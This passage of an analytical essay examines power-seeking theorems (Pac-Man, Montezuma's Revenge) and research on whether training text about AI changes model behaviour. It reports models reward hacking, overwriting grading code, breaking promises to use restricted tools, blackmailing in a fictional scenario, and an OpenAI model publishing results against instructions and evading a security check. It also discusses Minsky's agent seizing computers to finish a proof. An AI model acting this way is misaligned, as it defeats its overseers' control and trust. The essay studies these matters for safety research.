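Thorstad probably doesn't intend a different theorem. He also writes of "credences we might have", and his later argument about permutations assumes an agent with definite values. There he says that facts about how many harmful outcomes are available "do not figure in her current psychology" in a way that would move a superintelligent agent towards disaster. This is plausible and consistent with the theorems, which don't state that such facts figure in anyone's psychology.

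### Getting out of the first room

The agent's abilities matter much more directly, because an agent can only choose among outcomes it can bring about. Turner and Tadepalli give an example from *Montezuma's Revenge* in which the player gets a reward of 1 for the opening position and 0 for everything else. Any reasonable learning algorithm will train a player to stay put. If we swap the rewards for the opening position and for finishing the game, an algorithm that explores enough will train a player that finishes. Turner and Tadepalli judged in 2022 that most algorithms at the time could not do this, so the swap would not have redirected them toward finishing the game.

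Their main example of a poor explorer is DQN, which never gets out of the first room. They didn't train DQN themselves, but inferred this from results that Nair and colleagues published in 2015, in which the basic version scored zero. That score means DQN never picked up the key in the first room, which the player needs in order to leave. All the other items are outside, so if designers reward only items, the values they choose make no difference to DQN's training.

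This is a good argument about rewards for items, but it doesn't cover a reward that rises as the player gets closer to the key. That reward would give DQN something to learn from inside the first room. Whether an algorithm can get the player out of the room therefore depends partly on what its designers can reward.

In Turner and Tadepalli's example of a better explorer, swapping the rewards for the key and the sword makes the player leave. But by their own account, this player can also finish with both items. If every item has a positive reward, the two together are worth more than the key alone, so an optimal player would leave even without the swap. The swap matters only if the player isn't optimal. This player differs from DQN's mainly because it has learned how to get to the other rooms.

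The theorems exclude the case where all four items are worth zero. A trained player with no reward to guide it tends to stay in the first room. Permuting four zeros changes nothing, so no permutation would make the player leave.

Turner and Tadepalli's formal proofs are about a player that always gets the highest-reward outcome, not about a learning algorithm. In one proof, the reward depends on what is on the screen at step 1,000. They divide the possible screens into two groups: those the player can reach only by leaving the first room, and the rest. If the first group is at least n times as large as the second, leaving is favored by a factor of n. A player might also leave, come back and wait, and end with a screen it could have reached by staying. They don't count that screen as evidence of leaving, so the proof can only understate how often the player leaves.

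Their claims about the game therefore have very different kinds of support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| A player that maximises the reward of the final screen tends to leave the first room | Proof, assuming that at least as many screens require leaving as don't |
| With positive rewards for items, such a player leaves by a factor of at least three | Proof, assuming that it has time to fetch a sword, a torch or an amulet |
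| Rewards for items can't get DQN out of the first room | Inference from published scores |
| Swapping rewards can get a better explorer out | Informal argument |
| Go-Explore is easier still to redirect | Judgement about how well it explores |
| More impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable | Speculation, by their own description |

The learner that gets 100 tries at choosing among five moves is a simpler case. Turner and Tadepalli first offer what they call a heuristic argument that it should behave almost like a maximiser, because after enough tries it has probably tried every move. Their appendix gives a more careful proof, but it treats the chance of finding the best move as practically 1. That is reasonable for a learner that experiments on 10% of its tries, for which their lower bound on this chance is 92%. The bound falls to 22% if the learner experiments on only 1% of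 its tries.

This learner starts with no information about its rewards, so the theorem can cover an agent that doesn't know its objective in advance. But the agent does have to be able to try things. Each of the learner's five moves takes one button press, whereas fetching the key in *Montezuma's Revenge* takes a long sequence. If only one exact sequence of 20 presses worked, a player pressing five buttons at random would find it about once in 95 trillion attempts. Go-Explore's advantage is that it discovers distant outcomes and records how to get back to them.

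### What Pac-Man can reach

Turner has suggested applying the theorems to planners with limited abilities by leaving out everything the agent can't bring about. Such an agent chooses, perhaps imperfectly, among the things it "knows how to do". The theorems still apply if, within that smaller set, the options that preserve power contain copies of the options that don't.

The Pac-Man example shows how much depends on the size of the set. Suppose Pac-Man maximises utility, and the ghost, cherry and apple are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order.

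| Outcomes he can reach | Orders in which he survives |
|---|---|
| Ghost | 0 of 6 |
| Ghost and cherry | 3 of 6 |
| Ghost, cherry and apple | 4 of 6 |

Pac-Man has the same goals and the same rule of choice in the first row as in the last, but in the first row he behaves like the stubborn chooser because he can only die. Once he can reach the cherry, he survives whenever it is worth more than the ghost, which is half the time. The apple gives him a second option that could be worth more than the ghost.

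More know-how doesn't always strengthen the tendency to survive. Suppose Pac-Man can reach the ghost and both fruits, so he survives in two thirds of the possible orderings of their utilities. He then learns to reach a second ghost, with a utility different from the other three. Two of his four outcomes are now fatal, and he survives in 12 of the 24 possible orderings, or one half.

In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli said that optimal policies already tend towards self-preservation, but that the trained agents of the time could not learn the complex series of actions needed to stay on against their designers' wishes, and so were not dangerous. This is reassuring only about agents that still lack that skill.

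Knowledge of the environment can also change the count, but only by changing what the agent can do. Suppose Pac-Man can reach the ghost and the cherry, and someone describes the apple to him in detail. If he can't reach the apple, he still survives in three of the six orders. If the description includes a route he can follow, he survives in four. He would also survive in four if someone knocked down the wall in front of the apple and he learned to walk through the gap by habit, even if he could never say where the apple was.

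The theorems therefore assume nothing about an agent's propositional knowledge, but what they imply about a system depends on its know-how. A map of a maze can give a planner more know-how, but a proof that survival is usually optimal doesn't give it any new routes.

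## Can a system prove the theorems without acting as they describe?

A proof gives a system no new routes through a maze, but it might affect which of the available routes the system takes. To show that it doesn't have to, we need only one system that proves the theorems and has no tendency to act as they describe, and a very simple program is enough.

A formal proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule of inference. One such rule takes "P" and "if P, then Q" and yields "Q". A computer can check a list like this mechanically. It can also generate every possible list, shortest first, and print the ones that pass the check. The argument then goes as follows:

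1. The power-seeking theorems have ordinary mathematical proofs, which someone could write out as formal proofs of finite length.
2. A program that generates every possible list will therefore eventually print a proof of each theorem.
3. The program does the same thing whatever its users want. It has no objective for anyone to set, and nothing it has printed affects what it does next.
4. The program therefore proves the theorems without any disposition to avoid shutdown, acquire resources or keep its options open.
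5. So proving the theorems doesn't imply a disposition to act as they describe.

The program would take far longer than the age of the universe to reach anything interesting. That doesn't affect the argument, which is only about what is possible, but it means practical provers have to work differently.

A system can also act as the theorems describe without being able to prove them. The tipping tabletop, for example, comes to rest with a fruit at the bottom in four arrangements out of six.

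We could improve a program like this until it can restate the theorems in its own words, apply them to new mazes and pass an exam on them. It still wouldn't act as they describe, as long as it only produces sentences and has no disposition to choose them for their effects on the world. This answers the objection that the original program doesn't know the theorems in any interesting sense. If we instead define knowing a theorem to include acting on it, the link between knowing and acting is true by definition, and we would learn nothing about propositional knowledge.

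### The theorem in Pac-Man's memory

Now suppose the theorem is stored in the memory of an agent that has to choose. Pac-Man again faces the ghost, the cherry and the apple, which are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. He either maximises utility or always runs to the ghost, and his memory either holds the theorem and its proof or is empty. For each combination, the table gives the number of orders in which he survives.

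| | Maximiser | Always the ghost |
|---|---|---|
| Memory holds the theorem | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Memory is empty | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Turner and Tadepalli define these two choosers with formulas that do not include the contents of memory, so filling the memory does not change what the choosers do.

The rows match because neither Pac-Man reads his memory. A third Pac-Man might go to the cherry if he finds the theorem there and to the ghost if he doesn't. He survives in all six orders with the theorem and in none without it. A fourth might do the opposite. Stored knowledge can therefore save or kill a Pac-Man if his procedure includes an instruction to look it up and respond. The theorem's content hardly matters to these two, who could check for some other text instead.

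### What the Tortoise lacked

Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", a dialogue published in the philosophical journal *Mind* in 1895, is about a similar gap. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to each other. The Tortoise grants that both sides are equal to the same thing, and that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, but he doesn't yet accept the conclusion.

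Achilles replies that if the two premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts that too, has Achilles write it down as a third premise, and asks why he must now accept the conclusion. Achilles then needs a fourth premise, that if the first three are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts the fourth as well, and they can go on like this forever.

The usual lesson is that a rule of inference is not just another premise. A logical system with a thousand axioms and no rules of inference can prove only those axioms.

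The same holds for action. Suppose the always-ghost Pac-Man has three sentences in his memory: "Survival is best in four of the six orders", "My order is one of the four" and "So survival is best for me". He runs to the ghost. If we add "I should do whatever is best for me", he still runs to the ghost. He lacks a rule that changes his direction based on what is in his memory, and adding more sentences can't replace that rule.

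A prover can't be quite like the Tortoise, because it needs rules of inference to prove anything. Those rules derive new sentences from existing ones, and the prover may have no rule that turns a sentence into a movement.

Carroll's dialogue shows only that some such rule is necessary, not that any particular system lacks one. Most people usually have one. Engineers add one whenever they connect a language model to a web browser, because the surrounding software then carries out what the model writes.

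### Does judging an act best already motivate?

Some philosophers think that judging an act to be best involves some motivation to do it. On this view, a man who says he ought to visit his mother, but has no motivation to visit her, hasn't really made the judgement. If this view is right, it may seem that a system that proves power-seeking is usually optimal must have some motivation to seek power.

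But the theorems don't contain a judgement of that kind. For Turner and colleagues, an action is always instrumental to some objective, so calling it instrumental means nothing until we name the objective. The theorems are about how many objectives an action would serve best, and they don't specify which objective anyone has. A dietician can know that most marathon runners should eat pasta the night before a race without judging that she should eat pasta tonight.

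To get from the theorem to a judgement about what is best for itself, a system needs a premise about its own objective, and with that premise it may not need the theorem. Suppose Pac-Man proves the theorem and always does what he judges best for him. If the ghost is worth 10 to him, he runs to it, and he is right to. He goes to the cherry if that is worth 10, as he would have done without the theorem. So even if these philosophers are right about motivation, he survives in four of the six orders.

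The objection is stronger for a system that expects to learn its objective later, because such a system has a good reason to keep its options open. But it has that reason only because it aims to satisfy its utility function, whatever that turns out to be. A prover with no goals can follow the same reasoning without acquiring a reason to survive.

### The theorem as a shortcut

A planner short of time could use the theorem to save work. Suppose Pac-Man can inspect only one side of the fork and then has to take that side. If he chooses the side by tossing a coin, he meets the ghost half the time. If he uses the theorem, he inspects the fruit side, takes the better fruit and always survives. The better fruit is worth 10 in four orders and 5 in two, so his average utility rises from about 6.7 to 8.3.

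Knowing the theorem changes what this Pac-Man does, but it helps him only because he already chooses outcomes by their utility. A maximiser with time to inspect both sides gets 10 every time and has no use for the theorem, and neither does the Pac-Man who always runs to the ghost. A hurried minimiser could use the same shortcut, taking the fruit side to look for the worse fruit.

The shortcut can also mislead, because it treats the planner's utility function as a typical member of its orbit. Suppose the patient robot's designers make "off" the best state nine times in ten. The robot switches itself off that often if it does the full calculation, but never does so if it relies on the theorem and doesn't consider switching off.

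Teaching a system the theorem could make it more dangerous in this way, but only if the system is a planner that selects among outcomes, can't do the full calculation, and ignores what it could find out about its own objective. A prover that outputs only proofs doesn't do that calculation, so it can't use the theorem as a shortcut.

### Why this doesn't certify a prover as safe

None of this shows that systems that can prove the theorems are safe. The reversed version of Turner and Tadepalli's numerical chooser survives only on input 1 of 6. It isn't retargetable towards survival, so the theorem doesn't predict that it tends to survive.

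If someone deploys the reversed chooser with its input fixed at 1, it survives every time. The original chooser meets the theorem's condition but dies every time on the same input.

Retargetability is sufficient for a tendency to seek power across parameters. A system that isn't retargetable could still seek power under the one parameter its owners use, and a retargetable system could be harmless under it. So whether a prover is retargetable towards power doesn't establish whether it is safe or dangerous. Developers and critics both need to look at what it does with the inputs it will actually receive.

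The independence argument also can't show that a particular prover doesn't seek power. According to the argument, a system can prove the theorems without seeking power, but that leaves open how many provers do seek it. Proving the theorems and seeking power could be correlated because they have a common cause. Carrying a lighter doesn't cause lung cancer, but people who carry lighters get it more often because more of them smoke.

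Suppose that 20 out of 100 future systems can carry out long plans in the world. Of those 20, 16 can prove hard theorems, compared with 8 of the other 80. Then two-thirds of the provers (16 of 24) can carry out long plans, compared with about one in twenty of the other systems (4 of 76). I made these numbers up, but they show how proving theorems could be strong evidence of a dangerous ability without contributing to it.

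### When is a prover itself a chooser?

Unlike the program that prints every proof, a practical prover has to pick the more promising steps. If ten steps are possible at each point, there are 10^50 ways to take 50 steps, and no computer can try them all. Which steps are promising depends on the theorem to be proved.

Proof search is therefore a decision procedure in Turner and Tadepalli's sense. The parameter θ is the conjecture, and the outcomes are the derivations the prover might produce. Given a different conjecture, the prover produces a different derivation.

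A theorem prover can itself have the tendency that the theorems describe. Suppose a prover can start either with a chain of steps that leads only to conjecture 1 or with a lemma that implies both conjecture 2 and conjecture 3. Given each conjecture in turn, it proves the lemma for two of the three. Changing its target from conjecture 1 to either of the others switches it from the chain to the lemma, so it is retargetable in the same way as Pac-Man. The lemma also keeps more options open, as survival does in Pac-Man. In this small formal setting, the prover tends to seek power, where power means having proved a useful lemma.

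Marvin Minsky's agent, which might turn the planet into computing resources to prove the Riemann hypothesis, is much more worrying than an ordinary prover. Yet both could work on the same conjecture with the same rules of inference and mathematical knowledge, including a proof of every power-seeking theorem.

An ordinary prover selects among derivations, whereas Minsky's agent selects among states of the world. Acquiring another computer isn't a step in any derivation, but in some states of the world more computers are working on the problem. Suppose the search would take one computer 1,000 years and can be divided evenly between machines. A thousand computers would finish in a year. An agent whose goal is to get the proof soon therefore has a reason to get 999 more computers, while the prover keeps running on its single computer for 1,000 years.

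All provers affect the world, at least by using electricity and giving people proofs to read. That doesn't make them like Minsky's agent, because a system can have effects without selecting for them. But training can select for effects that the developers didn't intend. If developers reward a model whenever human graders accept its proofs, a flawed proof that persuades the graders gets the same reward as a valid one. Training then selects among outcomes that include the graders' reactions, and the model may learn to write proofs that persuade them. Checking proofs by computer removes most of this problem, because a proof's persuasiveness doesn't affect whether a proof checker accepts it.

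### A scientist that only answers questions

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a powerful "Scientist AI" that, like a system that only proves the theorems, is meant to understand the world rather than pursue goals in it. Its world model generates theories that explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

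They describe agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, its goal-directedness and its *affordances*, the actions open to it. They write that a person with locked-in syndrome can be highly intelligent and still have no affordances. They count knowledge and reasoning as part of intelligence, so knowledge can make a system more of an agent, but it doesn't supply goal-directedness or affordances.

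"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" also makes a much broader version of the independence claim, arguing that a system can model agents without being one. The Scientist AI it proposes is meant to understand agents that deceive people or tamper with their own rewards, and to predict what they will do. If the paper is right, a system could know far more about power-seeking than a theorem about permutations and still not seek power.

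Several safeguards are supposed to keep it that way. The training objective doesn't depend on what happens when the system interacts with the world. People can also ask for predictions about an imaginary world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence. Otherwise, an election forecast might come true because it swayed voters, and a system scored on accuracy could end up favouring such forecasts.

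Bengio and colleagues raise the most serious objection themselves. Someone could ask the Scientist AI what to do to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. They acknowledge that this would turn it into an agent, and rely on technical guardrails, security and the law to prevent it. We could turn a harmless system into Minsky's agent in the same way, by repeatedly asking which action would make a proof of the Riemann hypothesis most likely this year and carrying out the answer. Each answer could be an honest estimate of a probability, but the loop would select among states of the world. A system that is not an agent by itself can therefore become part of one when used this way.

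Experiments raise a related difficulty. Bengio and colleagues want the system to help design them, but they also list greater knowledge of one's environment among the instrumental goals that make agents dangerous. A system that ran whichever experiment was most informative would be pursuing that goal. The difficulty is much smaller if the system only estimates what each experiment would reveal and people decide which ones to run. The system would still have some influence because, as Bengio and colleagues note, even an AI confined to an isolated computer can communicate with its operators.

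Bengio and colleagues' strongest safety guarantee also holds only in the limit, when the system reaches the single best solution to its training objective. They expect more computing power to bring the system closer to that solution, but any system people build will only approximate it. The paper is a research plan, and its argument contains no equations. They also say that competition between companies and between countries is selecting for more agentic systems, so even a Scientist AI that worked perfectly might lose out to agents. Their partial answer is to use it as a guardrail that would estimate the harm from an agent's proposed action and block the action if the risk was too high.

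### AI systems that prove theorems

Turner and Tadepalli's main theorem has a short proof by counting, and AI systems have reportedly proved much harder results recently. These systems differ in what they can do besides write proofs.

An experimental OpenAI model came close to being a pure prover in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, it solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It worked within the contest's time limits, without the internet, code or other tools, and produced only text. Three former medallists graded its proofs. But an OpenAI researcher said the same reinforcement learning system had also helped train ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. So it was the lack of tools, rather than the training method, that confined the model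 to proofs in the contest.

By August 2026, AI systems were working on much harder mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results on long-standing open problems from an internal version of Astra, then the company's next major model. Staff prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then rewrote each argument in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI put the total cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. A prover would gain little from taking over more computers at that price, so the incentive in Minsky's example depends on the conjecture being very hard.

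The Navier–Stokes problem is that hard. It asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, and it had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an internal system's proof that they can. Business Today's *OpenAI says it cracked 90 year old, Navier Stokes maths problem* describes around 10,000 AI agents, in groups given different versions of the problem. OpenAI asked some to find a proof and others to find a counterexample, which is a clear case of directing a search by changing the conjecture. The agents exchanged about 2.7 million messages and reached their result after about 88 hours.

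The search resembles Minsky's example in that it used an enormous amount of computing power on one conjecture. But OpenAI's staff decided to deploy 10,000 agents, whereas the system in Minsky's example makes that decision itself.

In October 2026, OpenAI released many more results from the same internal model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that the company said most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* equates the average result to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's top subscription service.

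Some of the results may not be proved. Many have Lean versions, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, and some did. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* cites a Retraction Watch report that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

The October announcement mentions no unwanted actions by the model. That is weak evidence that there were none, because a company is unlikely to report them in an announcement about mathematics. The announcement also doesn't describe the model's tools, so "a single agent" could mean anything from a text generator to a system with full use of a computer.

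OpenAI had already found that one of its models that was good at mathematics also chose actions. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a general-purpose model that the company designed to work on its own for very long periods. In May, this model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. OpenAI staff also used it for other tasks, in which it could act on computer systems.

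During this limited use, the model sometimes acted outside its instructions. Earlier models usually stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case it published its results outside the company, although it had been told to report them only internally. It was following the rules of the public benchmark it was working on, which called for public submissions. In another case it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its assigned problem and evaded a security check in the process.

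OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it further and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions instead of single steps. It then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity.

These incidents are about the closest real systems have come to Minsky's example, though on a tiny scale. The model sought access it wasn't supposed to have because that access would help it finish its task. OpenAI attributes this to the model's persistence, which makes it good at open-ended problems but also gives it more opportunities for unwanted actions. Persistence may plausibly explain both its success in mathematics and its misbehaviour. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model reasoned from a theorem about power.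 OpenAI selected the handful of incidents it describes and gives no rate, so we can't tell from its account how common such behaviour is among systems that prove theorems.

OpenAI did find one case where a model's information changed its behaviour. Its models tended to lose track of their instructions during long tasks, and a model trained to remember them stayed within bounds for longer. Remembering helped because this model's actions already depend on the text in its context. It would not change what the always-ghost Pac-Man or Carroll's Tortoise does.

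## Can learning about power-seeking change what a trained model chooses?

Pac-Man's memory and his rule of choice were separate, so we could fill the memory without changing the rule. A language model has no such separation. The same weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, produce both its answer to an exam question about instrumental convergence and its decision whether to leave a shutdown script alone. Training on a text adjusts the weights to make that text more probable, and nothing in the method prevents it from changing weights that affect choices.

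### How a learned sentence can change a choice

A made-up model with three weights, a, b and c, can show the mechanism. Suppose the probability that it completes the sentence "When told to shut down, an AI will …" with "refuse" is σ(a + c), and the probability that it refuses when someone tells it to shut down is σ(b + c). The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. If a = 0, b = −2 and c = 0, the model completes the sentence with "refuse" 50% of the time and refuses to shut down 12% of the time.

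Now we train it on the sentence alone until it predicts refusal 90% of the time. The prediction depends equally on a and c, so training raises both by about 1.1. The model then refuses to shut down 29% of the time, although we never trained it to refuse.

If we then train the model on examples of shutting down until it again refuses only 12% of the time, b and c each fall by about 0.55. The model still predicts refusal 84% of the time, so it has kept most of what it learned even though its choices are back where they started. If c were fixed at 0, training on the sentence would not have changed its choices.

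Real models can behave like the version with a shared weight. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it answered in German. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the fact that changes the behaviour is in the training text, not the prompt.

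*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies the idea to the many web pages that speculate that AI will be hard to align. A model that learns from them that powerful AI systems tend to misbehave might then misbehave too. This worry is called self-fulfilling misalignment. The paper suggests filtering such "AI doom" text out of the training data.

### Documents that describe cheating

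A 2025 Anthropic experiment tested the effect of training on documents that describe reward hacking but don't demonstrate it. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that violates the intent of the request. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues generated two large sets of documents about Anthropic's model Claude, one in which Claude always hacks when it gets the chance and one in which it never does. Both sets use words related to reward hacking about equally often.

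They trained several models on one set or the other and then gave them tasks that tempt a model to cheat, such as writing a glowing phone review, where exaggerating the phone's features counted as a hack. The largest model hacked in 4.7% of cases before this training, 9.1% after the documents about a cheating Claude, and 3.5% after those about an honest one. A second model, Haiku, started at 4.1% and went to 7.2% after the cheating documents and 2.9% after the honest ones. Because the two sets used such similar vocabulary, the difference in results probably comes from what they claimed about Claude. But one model didn't hack more after the cheating documents, and a small one didn't hack less after the honest ones.

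Extreme cheating stayed rare. After further training that rewarded only the format of its answers, Haiku tried to overwrite the code that graded it in 0.09% of cases if it had read about a cheating Claude, and in 0.02% if it had read neither set.

More realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, removed nearly all of the increase in how often models deceived or overwrote tests. Slight increases in ordinary reward hacking remained, though some may be noise. But an effect that has disappeared from behaviour may still influence later learning. In another test, Hu and colleagues first trained models on helpful conversations until they rarely reasoned about reward, then rewarded them for hacking. All the models hacked more, but those earlier trained on text about Claude cheating reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

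One set of documents contained 92 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and the other contained 150 million. This is much more concentrated exposure than a model would get from ordinary web text. Hu and colleagues present the work as preliminary.

### Changing how training text portrays AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the text that models learn from in the first stage of training. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights. The first read ordinary web text, and the second read the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two read ordinary text with about 1% synthetic documents added, such as news articles and film plots, that gave examples of AI systems making high-stakes decisions. The systems chose badly in the third version's documents and well in the fourth's.

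Each model then answered thousands of questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action. Tice and colleagues designed the misaligned actions to be instrumentally appealing, for example by helping the AI avoid shutdown or acquire resources, so this test is unusually relevant to power-seeking. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

| Training text | Questions that the synthetic documents were based on | Questions from a textbook, with no matching documents |
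|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Stories about bad AIs raised the rate by six percentage points on familiar scenarios but not on new ones. Stories about good AIs had a much larger effect, which carried over to new scenarios. Filtering also helped, but the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as gloomy predictions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the predictions. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind because each run was expensive.

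The differences partly survived post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good AIs chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about bad AIs now did better than the ordinary one, which is the opposite of what the self-fulfilling hypothesis predicts. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training.

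Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting. A model this small can't carry out long tasks, and its answer may only be a prediction of what an AI in the story would do.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, repeated the experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about good AIs, another on the same number about bad AIs, and a third on neither. It then trained all three in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, without any safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the two copies that had read about AIs mostly scored alike, and each did at least as well as the third. In tests where the copies acted on computer systems, their average scores did not differ significantly.

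OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have helped by making alignment more salient. If so, documents about machines that misbehave can improve a model's behaviour, and we can't predict whether a document will make a model behave better or worse from how badly the machines in it behave.

Anthropic has reported longer-lasting gains. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on stories about AIs that behave admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. The model's blackmail rate in a fictional scenario fell from 65% to 19%. They also report that improvements of this kind lasted through reinforcement learning. Their documents, models and later training all differed from OpenAI's, so we can't tell which explains the different outcome. Each company was also testing its own models.

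### Models that know a rule and break it

Two studies from September 2026 show how much a model's statements can differ from its choices. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. A dispatcher can follow a charter, which never mentions cost, or hire the cheapest crew. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 worked examples in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest.

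When the charter and the lowest price later pointed to different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Baines and colleagues then repeated the last stage with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour the cheapest crew over the charter. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, the two models knew the charter about equally well and endorsed it at about the same rate. Similarly, the last round of training changed the three-weight model's choices but left most of its knowledge in place.

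Reinforcement learning also weakened the link between reading about the charter and following it. Reading about the charter made another model 34 points more likely to follow it with worked examples, but 8 points more likely with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning. When the model trained with reinforcement learning did reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

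Baines and colleagues also compared descriptions with demonstrations. Two of the charter's seven clauses appeared in the documents but not in the worked examples. Training on the documents raised compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gain shrank in both models when the researchers replaced the documents that showed dispatchers following those clauses with an equal amount of plain description. A theorem contains no demonstrations, so we might expect its effect to be weak too. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition.

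Jose and Stastny (2026) found in *Shallow Beliefs* that a belief can fail to guide what a model learns later, even if the model readily defends it. Earlier research had shown that models that learn to reward hack can start to misbehave more broadly. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged in a debate.

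Jose and Stastny next took the model trained on their documents and trained it on coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without training on the documents. Telling a model in its prompt during training that hacking was acceptable did prevent the broader misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny think their documents were too weak to override a link between cheating and bad character that the model had already learned from the web.

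### Imitation, self-description or means-end reasoning?

There are at least three ways in which descriptive text could change behaviour:

- **Imitation:** the model predicts what a described character would do and plays that part.
- **Changed self-description:** the model comes to represent itself as having a trait and acts to match.
- **Means-end reasoning:** the model learns that something serves a goal it already pursues, and so does it.

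Hu and colleagues' results fit all three explanations. Their documents said that Claude always hacks, which could support imitation or a new self-description. They also said that hacking is the most efficient way to maximise reward, which is a claim about means and ends. The documents about an honest Claude said that doing what the user wants is the best way to earn reward. They made the largest model reason about reward slightly more often (2.2% of cases, up from 0.5%) while it cheated less, which is a small hint of means-end reasoning.

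Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a fictional scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Changing the name doesn't change which actions would achieve the AI's goal, so means-end reasoning can't easily explain the result. This is some evidence that the model imitates characters. But Claude is the model's own name as well as a character in training documents, so the model may have been describing itself rather than imitating a character. The German-speaking Pangolin is a clearer case of imitation, since the descriptions were about a different chatbot.

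Jose and Stastny's second experiment also counts against means-end reasoning in one case. They wrote documents in which AIs that reward hack also tend to judge right and wrong by consequences. A model trained on these documents and then taught to cheat on coding problems gave many more consequentialist answers to moral questions. Neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone. The coding problems did not reward moral answers, so the model seems to have taken on the traits that the documents attributed to AIs that reward hack. It could have been imitating that kind of AI or have come to see itself as one.

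The best evidence for means-end reasoning comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote documents about what earns reward from a model's grader, the program that scores it in training. They avoided describing how any AI behaves, so that the model would have nothing to imitate. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. Another copy learned the reverse.

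Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. Højmark and colleagues ran this test on two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in its reinforcement learning and without safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
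| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The same pair of beliefs made a 16-point difference in the early version and a 78-point difference in the late one. Reinforcement learning had apparently made the model base its choices more on what it believed the grader wanted, so information about the grader now affected those choices more. Similarly, the hurried Pac-Man could use the theorem as a shortcut only because he already chose outcomes by their utility.

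The opposed preferences are meant to rule out a more innocent explanation, in which a model learns only that the grader likes a certain style of code and uses that style because it infers that users like it too. Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on models they had trained to please a known party, and on short coding tasks it identified the right party each time. They can't rule out effects from every other difference between the sets of documents. In the early version, both sets lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting level, probably because they drew attention to honesty.

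So in some cases the evidence can distinguish means-end reasoning from imitation and from a changed self-description, but it can't yet distinguish those two from each other. Asking models about themselves is unlikely to resolve this, since the two charter models gave the same account of themselves but chose differently.

### What could a proof change?

A formal proof about permutations does not depict an AI, so it gives a model no character to imitate or trait to adopt. A model could still use the theorems in means-end reasoning, but it would have to supply its own objective. Højmark and colleagues, by contrast, gave a model documents describing what its own grader rewards.

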